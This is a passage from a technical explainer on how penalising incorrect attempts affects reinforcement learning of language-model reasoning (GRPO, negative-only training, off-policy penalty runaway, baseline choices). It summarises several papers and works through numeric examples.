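The sum runs over all $N$ tokens in the batch, $A_k$ is the advantage of the attempt that token $k$ belongs to, and $g_k$ is the gradient of its log-probability. Each token's advantage therefore affects all the other tokens, in proportion to how closely their gradients align. Looking only at the model's last layer, Cheng and colleagues show that the alignment is large mainly for two occurrences of the same token in similar contexts, and that it contains the factor $(1-\pi_j)(1-\pi_k)$. Two occurrences with probability 0.5 give a factor of 0.25, while two with probability 0.95 give 0.0025. Tokens with high probability therefore barely affect one another, and most of the interaction is between tokens the model is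 less certain of.

They argue that the result is a hidden form of credit assignment. To test this, they let the model finish its reasoning many times with and without a given token and compared the success rates. In both correct and incorrect attempts, tokens that GRPO had made more likely had a more positive effect on the success rate than tokens it had made less likely. Training on correct attempts alone mostly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, which every attempt contains. Adding incorrect attempts shifted the emphasis towards words that matter to the reasoning.

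The cancellation requires a problem's correct and incorrect attempts to be in the same update. Standard training software can separate them by randomly splitting a batch into smaller ones. Cheng and colleagues kept attempts at the same problem together and required a minimum share of each kind. With both changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 45.0, though much of that gain comes from avoiding a collapse that occurred in the unmodified run. Two smaller models gained 4.2 and 1.7 points. When nearly all attempts failed or nearly all succeeded, the difference in value between boosted and suppressed tokens shrank or turned negative. The uniform penalty is therefore least able to spare good steps on hard problems with rare successes. An offline run that shuffles its stored attempts one by one would presumably lose the cancellation too.

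Cancellation is also incomplete. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives the example of two attempts that both define $x$ as the number of apples, but then one multiplies 5 by 3 while the other adds them. The reward gives a useful training signal only where the attempts diverge, but the shared opening still receives a small update whose sign changes from step to step.

### Correct attempts that barely gain

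If shared steps cancel, a correct attempt gains probability only on the steps that are its own, and it loses some on any shared step with a negative weight. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call the outcome *lazy likelihood displacement*. It occurs for a correct attempt $y^+$ when

$$\ln \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

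for some small $\epsilon \ge 0$, so that the attempt has gained almost nothing or has lost ground. The name builds on earlier work on DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) had described "likelihood displacement", in which preferred answers become less likely while the training loss keeps improving. That is harmless when equally good answers take their place. It can be catastrophic when the probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning.

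To see the effect in GRPO, Deng and colleagues sampled eight attempts per question from three small models and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect attempts. For each question they reset the model, made one update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct attempts. For many questions it hardly changed, and for a considerable share of the questions from the AIME, an American competition, it fell when the model was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Removing the penalties made the gains much larger, by several times for many of the questions that had gained least. In a few cases, removing them made the gain smaller.

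In the worst-affected questions, the incorrect attempts were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format. One question was to count the odd primes below 30. The correct and incorrect attempts both listed the primes correctly, but the incorrect one stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The tokens whose penalties most damaged the correct attempt included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which the incorrect attempt had used properly.

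The two attempts were worded differently, so this effect goes further than cancellation between identical sentences. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the token's output vector, which is the same at every position, by a *hidden state*, the model's internal summary of the text so far. Penalising "prime" after one piece of text therefore lowers its logit after every text with a similar hidden state. Deng and colleagues used this to score each question, combining the similarity of the hidden states with the similarity of the prediction errors. For two models, the overlap between the ten highest-scoring questions and the ten whose correct attempts had gained least was 50% and 60%, against about 18% and 21% by chance.

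After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 over five benchmarks with GRPO and 39.8 with the version without penalties, even though penalties had held back the probability of correct attempts. A third version, which spared only the tokens with the most harmful influence from the penalty, reached 41.9. It also beat GRPO on the other models, by at most 2.4 points. That largest gain, on Qwen2.5-3B, comes entirely from solving five more problems on a single 40-problem benchmark, so the accuracy results are weak evidence. The one-update measurements are stronger evidence, because sparing the selected tokens raised the probability of correct attempts much more than sparing the same number at random.

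A slow rise in the probability of correct attempts may therefore mean either that training has stopped rewarding boilerplate that every attempt contains, as Cheng and colleagues found, or that it is suppressing reasoning that the correct attempts need. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues that penalties can hinder the learning of correct answers but that dropping them altogether loses something useful, so the remedy should work on individual tokens. *ResRL* is motivated by the same concern that penalties suppress what correct and incorrect attempts share.

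Penalising every token does more harm when the incorrect attempt is long and its tokens are improbable. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines models that look up information before answering. In one case, the model ran a single search and answered "Sam-I-Am" in the correct attempt, but began the incorrect one with a long, improbable stretch of reasoning. The long attempt contributes many more negative terms, and each is large because improbable tokens have large gradients (the factor $1-\pi_y$ above). A few such attempts can dominate the update and start what the paper calls a "death spiral".

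### Training on incorrect attempts alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that a model trained only on penalties can do very well despite these side effects. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight attempts per problem, a reward of +1 for correct attempts and −1 for incorrect ones, and no baseline. One run used only the correct attempts and another only the incorrect ones. Both sampled new attempts from the current model throughout training.

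They measured pass@k for $k$ up to 256. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at three values of $k$. PPO is an older algorithm similar to GRPO, but it estimates the baseline with a second network.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 / 16 / 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 / 16 / 256 | AMC23, k = 1 / 16 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 91.6 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 22.2 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 85.1 / 100.0 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 / 86.2 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 21.7 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 80.3 / 92.5 |
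| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7 / 92.4 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 29.3 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 87.6 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 90.6 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 28.4 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 85.1 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 91.7 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 26.6 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 85.3 / 97.5 |
| Reweighted, correct × 0.1 | 76.6 / 92.4 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 29.7 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 87.8 / 97.5 |

With one attempt, the penalties-only model came within two points of the best method on every benchmark, though it had never imitated a correct solution. With many attempts it was ahead of GRPO and PPO. Imitation alone did well at $k=1$ but fell behind the untrained model from four attempts on MATH and from eight on AMC23. (The differences at $k=256$ are small in absolute terms outside MATH. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 3.4 points between the last row and the penalties-only row are one problem.)

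The methods differed more sharply on Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering or reply more directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode to see which method would bring out the ability it already had. Imitation didn't improve the model and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC23. With penalties alone, it scored 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, about the same as with GRPO (93.9% and 98.2%) and in its own long-reasoning mode (94.5% and 97.8%).

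Zhu and colleagues explain the results with the same softmax formula. Imitation raises the probability of the sampled tokens and lowers that of all others, including good alternatives. A penalty raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probability, so it keeps the model's preferences among them. Because of the factor $1-\pi_y$, it also barely changes near-certain tokens, such as those fixed by ordinary grammar, and it stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. The argument is sound when the penalised token is the most likely one, but when that token is unlikely, the same proportional increase concentrates probability on the most likely token.

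With rewards of 0 and 1, the two runs amount to using baselines of 0 and 1, and with fresh attempts the baseline doesn't change the average update. The difference between the runs must therefore come from using only eight attempts at a time, and from the optimiser and other details of training. Eight attempts cover a tiny part of the ways to solve a problem, so what happens to the ways that weren't sampled matters a lot. With stored attempts, the baseline does change the average update, so Zhu and colleagues' results are poor evidence for penalising incorrect attempts in a fixed store.

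The reweighted method, W-REINFORCE, keeps both kinds of attempt but multiplies the weight on correct ones by 0.1. In the counting example, the two successes would push up with a total weight of 0.2 and the six failures would push down with a total weight of 6, which is 30 times as much. On a problem that the model solves nine times in ten, the two pushes would nearly balance. Penalties alone led to a noticeable decline in performance after hundreds of updates, which W-REINFORCE avoided by keeping a small weight on correct attempts.

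*Mirage or Method?* (2025) narrows the finding by repeating the comparison on tasks where the model starts out strong and on tasks where it starts out weak. When the model was strong, either correct or incorrect attempts alone were enough, but on logic puzzles that the model was bad at, imitating correct attempts consistently beat penalising incorrect ones. This fits the softmax account, since a penalty shifts probability towards outputs that were already likely, and a weak model's likely alternatives may be wrong too. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that correct attempts sharpen existing good patterns, incorrect ones promote exploration, and training needs both.

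### How hard to push down

Decugis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied the balance between the two directly. They write the update for a problem as

$$g = m_S \nabla_S - m_F \nabla_F$$

Here $\nabla_S$ is the average gradient direction of the successful attempts and $\nabla_F$ that of the failed ones. The *positive gradient mass* $m_S$ is the success rate times the weight on each success, and the *negative gradient mass* $m_F$ is the failure rate times the weight on each failure. With the mean baseline, both masses equal $p(1-p)$. Multiplying this by the eight attempts in the counting example gives 1.5 in each direction, as before.

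Many methods tilt this balance by moving the baseline, but the tilt then varies with the difficulty of the problem, so it is unclear whether the tilt or the difficulty causes an effect. W-REINFORCE, for example, is at 30 to 1 on one problem and near balance on another. Decugis and colleagues instead divide every negative advantage by a constant $\delta$, so that $m_S/m_F = \delta$ on all problems and the negative-to-positive ratio, $\rho$, is $1/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$, each of the six incorrect attempts in the example gets −0.5, and the downward total is 3.0 against 1.5 upward. As $\delta$ grows without limit, the penalties shrink to zero and the method becomes rejection-sampling fine-tuning with fresh attempts.

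They tracked the *entropy* of the model's predictions, $-\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$, which is close to zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A positive bias made entropy collapse. Correct attempts have similar hidden states, so rewarding them keeps pushing the model in the same few directions, and it eventually memorises. A negative bias inflated entropy, and the model began to forget what it had learned from supervised training.

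The inflation comes from tokens that no attempt contains. Each success pushes such a token $j$ down slightly and each failure pushes it up, for a net logit push of

$$-\Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\,\pi_j$$

With the mean baseline, the advantages sum to zero, so unsampled tokens do not change. With $\delta = 0.5$, they sum to −1.5 in the example, so all unsampled tokens rise. The rise would be negligible under plain gradient steps for a token with a probability of one in a million. However, most training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step so that small gradients also produce steps of normal size. Every unsampled token then rises by about the same amount, however implausible it is. Decugis and colleagues compare this to supervised training on tokens that the model never writes.

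That also explains how penalties can sharpen a model's distribution in some studies and flatten it in others. In the three-token example, the favourite gains probability relative to the other tokens because its logit rises most. If the optimiser evens out the rises, the favourite loses that advantage, and probability can spread across the many thousands of unlikely tokens in the vocabulary.

The best setting differed between models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Decugis and colleagues used $\delta$ of 0.3 and 0.5, which multiplies the penalties by 3.3 and 2. For CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, they used 0.8, which multiplies them by only 1.25. Both models trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They suggest that a small model's correct solutions rely on a few brittle patterns, so rewarding them speeds up the collapse, while a larger model's correct solutions are more trustworthy. The comparison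 can't show that size is the cause, because it includes only one model at each size, and the two come from different families and had different earlier training. Decugis and colleagues advise starting with equal masses and penalising failures more only if entropy collapses.

Their method, FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy), automates this rule. It sets $\delta$ to one plus the current entropy minus a target entropy, and keeps $\delta$ between 0.3 and 1. A target of about half the initial entropy works well. If entropy falls 0.4 below the target, $\delta$ becomes 0.6 and the penalties grow by two thirds. FADE also gives more weight to problems whose success rate is near the model's current average. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, it beat the best fixed settings at every pass@k.

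Some of the advantage that Zhu and colleagues found for penalties at large $k$ may come from problem difficulty, though they credit it to the entropy that penalties preserve. A penalties-only run draws most of its signal from hard problems, where most failures occur, and an imitation-only run draws most of its signal from easy ones. Decugis and colleagues found that pass@k at large $k$ depends mainly on which problems get the weight, with the best results at 100 attempts when training focused on problems solved 25–40% of the time. They also found that higher entropy did not go with more varied solutions and, if anything, went with less varied ones.

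### Which mistakes teach most

An incorrect attempt that resembles a correct solution seems more informative than gibberish, since it shows exactly where the attempt went wrong. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this on multiple-choice science questions. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong answers, then scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Accuracy was 60% for the original model, 66% with the first copy alone and 81% with both. Most of the gain came early, with nearly 15 points added when the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128.

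Of the wrong answers used, wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other science questions and then unrelated text, though even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%. The copy trained on correct answers had raised their probability without much lowering that of plausible wrong answers, and the second copy helped distinguish between the two.

Hamdan and Yuret's set-up avoids every side effect described above, because nothing is penalised during training. The second copy learns to imitate wrong answers, and the subtraction happens only when the options are scored. Their result therefore shows that near misses are informative, but not that a penalty is a safe way to extract the information. The combined model also can't easily write solutions.

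Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, penalised full incorrect solutions. They first trained a model to write plausible but incorrect solutions, rewarding well-formed solutions with an incorrect answer and adding a bonus for reasoning that automatic judges rated highly. They then used DPO to continue training three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, pairing each model's own correct attempts with these plausible failures. A comparison run used ordinary incorrect attempts, selected by their final answer. The table shows the paper's reported average scores over seven benchmarks.

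| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO, ordinary failures | Then DPO, plausible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on plausible failures gave better results than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but improved on the starting point by only about half a point or less. The harm from ordinary failures was clearer. Training on them left every model worse than before, by almost four points for the 3B model. Di and colleagues found that most ordinary failures contained obvious errors of logic, while plausible ones more often applied a wrong theorem or a false fact within coherent reasoning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes squeezing to easy negatives like these ordinary failures, which may be why they made the models worse instead of just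 having little effect.

One of their control experiments shows the harm of penalising good reasoning. Applying DPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with plausible failures as the rejected solutions, raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 34.5. When the generated solutions no longer had to be wrong, so that correct ones could also be rejected, the average fell to 27.0, which is 6.3 points below the original model's score.

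Penalising near misses has both benefits and risks because they resemble correct attempts. The error stands out, but the penalty also falls on the sound steps around it. Deng and colleagues found that correct attempts gained least on the questions whose failures were nearly right. The harm depends on whether a successful attempt contains the same sound steps. The attempt that answered 202 shares its three counts with a successful attempt. Reinforcing the successful attempt offsets at least part of the penalty on those counts, so more of the net penalty falls on the faulty subtraction. The two attempts that found the route through last digits share it with no successful attempt, so there is no similar offset for them.

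## Why penalties run away when stored attempts are reused

When attempts are freshly sampled from the model, a penalty weakens as it takes effect. Suppose the model often writes the attempt that answers 202. Each penalty makes that attempt less likely, so later batches contain fewer copies of it to penalise. As Le Roux and colleagues point out, an attempt with a tiny probability is unlikely to appear in on-policy data. With a fixed store, the penalty doesn't weaken in this way, because the attempt returns on every pass with the same weight, however unlikely it has become.

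### An objective with no upper bound

With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, the plain update on attempts from a behaviour policy $\mu$ increases

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \mu(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The first sum, which RFT maximises, can't exceed zero, but the second part has no upper limit. If a tenth of the stored attempts are copies of one incorrect attempt, lowering its probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ adds 2.3 to the objective, and lowering it to $10^{-30}$ adds another 2.3. Neither change matters in practice, since the model would already almost never write the attempt. Yet each adds as much to the objective as lowering the probability from nearly 1 to $10^{-10}$.

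Lowering the baseline helps only by reducing the penalty. Le Roux and colleagues show that a baseline below zero pulls the policy back towards $\mu$, but in general guarantees stability only when it is low enough to discard the incorrect attempts completely.

Llama 3 8B was also trained with the plain update, using its 16 stored attempts at each GSM8K problem and no KL regularisation. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed as the model moved away from the behaviour policy. By the end, its outputs were overwhelmingly degenerate and lacked even the phrase that introduces the final answer.

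That run made a single pass over the data, so it never penalised the same attempt twice. The penalty probably ran away because the attempts resemble one another. Sixteen attempts at one problem share many phrases and mistakes, so training on the stored attempts kept penalising these after the model had stopped producing them. A penalty can therefore run away whenever the source of attempts is frozen, even if no attempt is reused.

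Reuse is much safer without penalties. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse a method that weights each sampled answer by a non-negative reward and refreshes its samples every $S$ updates. Between refreshes, the policy moves towards a fixed target, the sampling distribution reweighted by reward. They prove that, for a softmax choice among $K$ answers and with exact averages in place of samples, the policy converges to the best answer for any fixed $S$, provided the refreshes continue.

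Stale samples can even speed this up. If the best answer starts with a small probability $x$, on-policy training can stay near worse answers for at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ updates, while training with a suitable $S$ of about $1/x$ needs on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. With three answers ($K = 3$) and $x = 0.01$, that is roughly 10,000 updates against 460, ignoring constants.

### How one penalty sets up the next

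In a small example of this loop, a model chooses between two answers, each starting with probability 0.5, and training repeatedly penalises one of them with a step of size one. The log-odds in the table are the logarithm of the ratio of the penalised answer's probability to the other's. The last column multiplies the fall by the chance of sampling the penalised answer, which gives the average effect if training penalised that answer only when the model produced it.

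| Penalties so far | Probability | Next fall in log-odds, stored answer | Average fall, fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 1.84 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 1.97 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 2.00 | 0.004 |

With fresh answers the push fades almost to nothing. With a stored answer it doubles and then stays there.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, prove that this holds generally. Let $D_t = -\log \pi_t(y)$ measure how unlikely a stored answer has become after $t$ updates, and let $R_t$ be the squared length of the gradient of $\log \pi_t(y)$ with respect to the logits. If the answer has a fixed negative weight $A$, every update of size $\eta$ satisfies

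$$D_{t+1} \ge D_t + \eta\,|A|\,R_t, \qquad R_{t+1} \ge R_t$$

Each time a stored incorrect answer is penalised, it becomes less likely, and the next gradient is never smaller than the last. The proof relies on $-\log \pi$ being a convex function of the logits, as it is for the softmax. When an answer is imitated instead, with small enough steps, it becomes more likely and the gradient never grows.

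How bad the loop gets depends on the type of policy. The softmax gradient has a maximum length of $\sqrt{2}$, so the updates stop growing, but they don't shrink to zero, and the probability of the penalised answer falls exponentially. Some policies, such as those for robot control, draw a number from a normal distribution. Their gradient grows with the distance between the penalised number and the mean, and each repeated penalty multiplies that distance.

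*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a more severe "vicious cycle", in which the gradient of an incorrect attempt grows in proportion to $1/\pi$ as its probability falls. This can't be true of the gradient with respect to the logits, because the gradient of a softmax probability contains a factor of $\pi$ that cancels the $1/\pi$. The gradient for a penalised token's own logit can still grow, but only up to a limit, because it is proportional to $1-\pi$. Penalising a token with probability 0.9 until it is very unlikely makes this gradient about ten times as large. The gradients of the network's weights may grow further, since the limit applies only to the logits.

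Huo and colleagues checked the prediction on a small language model that solves arithmetic puzzles. They gave all incorrect answers the same weight and grouped them by the probability the model assigned to them. Even very unlikely answers produced substantial gradients.

### Where the pushes balance

Correct attempts can hold the policy in place if their pull is strong enough. Consider a single position in the text. Let $w_+$ be the total positive weight there, $w_-$ the total negative weight, and $\rho = w_-/w_+$ the negative-to-positive ratio. Let $m_+$ be the distribution of next tokens in the correct attempts and $m_-$ the distribution in the incorrect ones, with each attempt counted by its weight. The combined push on the logits is

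$$w_+\,(m_+ - \pi) \;-\; w_-\,(m_- - \pi)$$

Training settles where this is zero. Solving for $\pi$ gives the equilibrium that Huo and colleagues derive:

$$m^* = m_+ + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

Imitation alone would end at $m_+$. Penalties move the end point beyond $m_+$, away from $m_-$, by a distance that grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

Suppose correct attempts choose answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, while incorrect ones choose A 30% and B 70%. The formula then becomes $0.7 + 0.4\,\rho/(1-\rho)$.

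| $\rho$ | Value of the formula for A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Settles there |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | Settles there |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | Not a probability, so no finite equilibrium |
| 1 | Undefined | The logits drift at constant speed |
| 4 | 0.17 | Moves away from this point |

At $\rho = 0.5$, training keeps pushing A towards certainty, and the pushes never cancel. The limit here is $\rho = 3/7$ (about 0.43), where the negative and positive weights on B are equal in size.

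At $\rho = 1$ the terms in $\pi$ cancel, leaving a constant drift of $w_+(m_+ - m_-)$. Because this drift doesn't depend on the current policy, it doesn't slow as the model learns. If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are identical, the drift is zero, but nothing brings the policy back after a disturbance.

When $\rho$ is above 1, any stationary point repels the policy. At $\rho = 4$, a model moves towards A if its initial probability for A is above 0.17 and towards B if it is below, even though the data favour A. Smaller steps slow this down but don't prevent it. Tokens that appear in no stored attempt also gain probability, as they do with fresh attempts when penalties dominate, so heavy penalties could plausibly lead the model to produce nonsense.

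A ratio below 1 does not guarantee an equilibrium. An equilibrium exists only if every penalised token has more positive than negative weight at its position. An incorrect attempt taken as a whole can never meet this condition because it has no positive weight, so its equilibrium probability would be negative for any $\rho$ above zero. Positive and negative weight can balance only where correct and incorrect attempts overlap, and they overlap most near the start, before they diverge.

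This helps to explain the collapse that Le Roux and colleagues saw. About a third of their stored attempts were incorrect, so the overall ratio was only about 0.5. But with rewards of +1 and −1, a problem with two correct attempts and six incorrect ones has a ratio of 3. At either ratio, the later parts of incorrect attempts have little to balance them.

The theorem shows where the outputs go, but not whether accuracy suffers. In the two-answer case, the runaway only makes the model certain of the better answer. The theorem assumes that each logit can move independently, but a real network computes all its outputs from shared weights, so driving some logits towards minus infinity also disturbs others. It also assumes that training continues indefinitely on fixed data and advantages, so a short run may stop before any damage occurs.

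### Subtracting the mean reward gives a ratio of one

Subtracting the mean reward, the usual baseline, gives correct and incorrect attempts equal total weight at every success rate. The ratio is therefore always 1, which is the boundary between these regimes. GRPO's rescaling of the advantages doesn't change this ratio.

Training on frozen data with a mean baseline and no regularisation therefore sits at the critical point. Huo and colleagues do not report this result; it is an inference from their theorem. It holds most exactly at the first token, where every attempt at the problem starts. At later tokens, the ratio depends on which attempts reach a given piece of text. The two attempts that use last digits include sentences that no correct attempt contains, so those sentences receive only penalties.

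Cao and colleagues support the inference with a different argument. They examine when the best possible policy is a stationary point of an off-policy update, meaning that training would stay there if it arrived. The best policy is generally not a stationary point when the update uses a mean baseline without importance ratios for whole attempts or KL regularisation. Correct attempts still have positive advantages and incorrect ones negative advantages, so the update keeps changing the policy.

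KL regularisation changes this by altering the reward itself. With strength $\lambda$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, each attempt's reward becomes

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An incorrect attempt thus gains reward as the policy makes it less likely than the reference model does. At the best regularised policy, all attempts have the same adjusted reward, so every advantage is zero and the update stops. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens when the odds of a correct attempt against an incorrect one reach $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times their value under the reference model. However, to guarantee a good policy from a finite set of stored attempts, Cao and colleagues have to assume that the data cover everything any candidate policy might write, which is a strong assumption for long reasoning.

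For normally distributed policies, Huo and colleagues find that any pull towards a reference, however weak, restores an equilibrium at $\rho = 1$. The distance the policy moves before settling is inversely proportional to the strength of the pull, so a weak pull still lets it move far. When $\rho$ is above 1, an equilibrium requires a pull stronger than the surplus of negative weight.

Small changes to the baseline can move the ratio away from 1. Decugis and colleagues work out the weights for a mean baseline shifted by a constant. In the counting example, lowering the baseline from 0.25 to 0.15 gives totals of 1.7 for the correct attempts and 0.9 for the incorrect ones, a ratio of about 0.53. Some methods raise the baseline instead. CoRPO sets a minimum baseline so that it never rewards a failure in a weak group, and a minimum of 0.5 would raise the ratio in this example to 3.

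Longer incorrect attempts also raise the ratio when the loss sums over tokens without correcting for length. *BAPO* (2025) reports that positive samples were a minority of the training data and contributed less to the loss than negative samples. It attributes this to long attempts on difficult problems and to the many failures early in training. Yao and colleagues warn that the plain update can end at a poor policy when the data are poor and nothing limits the size of each update.

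### Removing the near penalties or the far ones

If the loop causes the collapse, removing penalties on answers that are already unlikely should prevent it. Huo and colleagues tested this in an artificial task, where they could control everything else. A small network receives six numbers and chooses a point on a plane from a normal distribution. The reward falls with distance from a hidden best point. For each input, the data contain four good points and eight bad ones. The bad points are all equally far from the best point, so they have the same negative advantage, but they lie at different distances from the network's current choice.

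Huo and colleagues called a bad point "far" if it was more than five standard deviations from the current choice, and they reclassified the points as the network changed. Every run used the same data, starting weights and order of batches.

| Change to the penalties | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove the near ones | Performance still collapses |
| Remove or cap the far ones | No collapse; reward recovers |
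| Scale all of them down equally | Also rescues the run |
| Move the far ones' total weight to the near ones | Partial recovery |

The first two rows show that the far penalties cause the collapse in this task. The third shows that a general reduction in penalties also keeps training stable, so singling out the far ones isn't necessary. The partial recovery in the last row suggests that both the total penalty and its placement matter.

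A second experiment varied the strength of the penalties relative to imitation. Moderate penalties gave a higher reward on new inputs than imitation alone. Stronger penalties pushed the network past the best point, so reward fell, and the strongest caused collapse.

The task was designed to make this benefit possible. The good points are centred 0.7 units short of the target, and one bad point lies 0.5 units behind that centre, so moving away from it leads towards the target. If that were the only penalised point, the equilibrium formula would place the network on the target at $\rho \approx 0.58$. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn something from a penalty that it can't learn from imitation, but moving away from real mistakes need not lead towards a better solution.

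The collapse is also weaker evidence about language models because this task uses a normal distribution. The gradient of the penalty there keeps growing as the penalised attempt gets farther from the mean, whereas the gradient at a language model's logits levels off.

### Stale attempts in language models

Huo and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on a frozen set of arithmetic puzzles. Each puzzle had one correct expression and 9 to 16 incorrect ones, all written by a program. Before DPO, the model solved 10–14% of new puzzles within eight tries. Late in training, it solved 8.5%, and only about two thirds of its answers were valid expressions. The model collapsed at every strength tested, even though DPO makes smaller updates on a pair as the gap between the two answers widens. A method with an adjustable baseline did best at the setting that ignored the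 incorrect expressions, so the benefit of moderate penalties did not carry over to it.

Tian and colleagues examine a collapse more closely, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO with 1,024 updates on each frozen batch. GRPO multiplies each token's update by the token's importance ratio. With the standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training was stable but levelled off early because clipping removed more and more tokens. With a range of 0 to 5, training made strong early gains and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens in incorrect attempts dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to one.

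To find the harmful updates, they then marked each token in the incorrect attempts whose probability had fallen below a tiny fraction, such as one ten-thousandth, of its original value. Leaving out only the marked tokens did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the unmarked tokens after the first marked one did.

Penalties run away because GRPO weights each token in a stored attempt by that token's own importance ratio. A token with a ratio of 0.0001 receives almost no penalty. But the next token may still have a ratio near one, because the model would be likely to write it after the same text, even though it now almost never writes that text. GRPO therefore keeps penalising continuations of text that the model rarely produces. An importance ratio for the whole attempt would include the 0.0001 factor and shrink the penalties on every token after it.

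Old attempts remained useful once Tian and colleagues dropped any incorrect attempt containing such a token. Their four-batch schedule then averaged 48.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for standard GRPO. A single batch frozen for the entire run averaged 45.7%.

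## Limiting the penalty on whole attempts

When a model trains on stored data, an incorrect attempt keeps its full negative weight however unlikely it becomes, so the penalty can keep lowering its probability without limit. Discarding the attempt prevents this but loses whatever the model could have learned from it. Several methods instead keep the attempt and limit the penalty's effect. They reduce all penalties from the start, let each penalty fade as its attempt becomes less likely, or pull the policy back towards the model that generated the data.

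### Lowering the baseline

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), proposed by Arnal and colleagues, gives each attempt the weight $r_i - c$, where the baseline $c$ is slightly below the mean reward for that problem. With the mean as the baseline, the negative-to-positive ratio is 1. The lower baseline gives correct attempts more positive weight and incorrect ones less negative weight, so the ratio falls below 1.

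Arnal and colleagues prove where this leads for a policy that chooses among a finite list of complete answers, each with its own logit. Take rewards of 0 and 1, a behaviour policy $\mu$ with success rate $p$, and a baseline $c < p$. Training then converges to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)\,(r(y) - c) - \tau,\; 0\big)}{p - c}$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Without $\tau$ and the maximum, this is the equilibrium of Huo and colleagues, which can give some answers a negative probability. The theorem covers that case: such answers fall to zero, and $\tau$ trims the others to compensate.

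Suppose the behaviour policy solves a problem by one correct route 15% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The formula gives these end points:

| Baseline $c$ | First correct route | Second correct route | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 (the mean reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

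With any baseline $c$ from 0 to 0.25, the trained model always solves this problem. But a higher baseline shifts probability towards the more common of two equally good routes, and the model stops using the other route once $c$ passes about 0.21. When $c$ equals the mean reward, the model ends up giving only the answer with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-c)$, unless there is a tie. When $c$ is above the mean reward, the answer it ends up giving depends on where training started, and the final policy can be worse than the behaviour policy.

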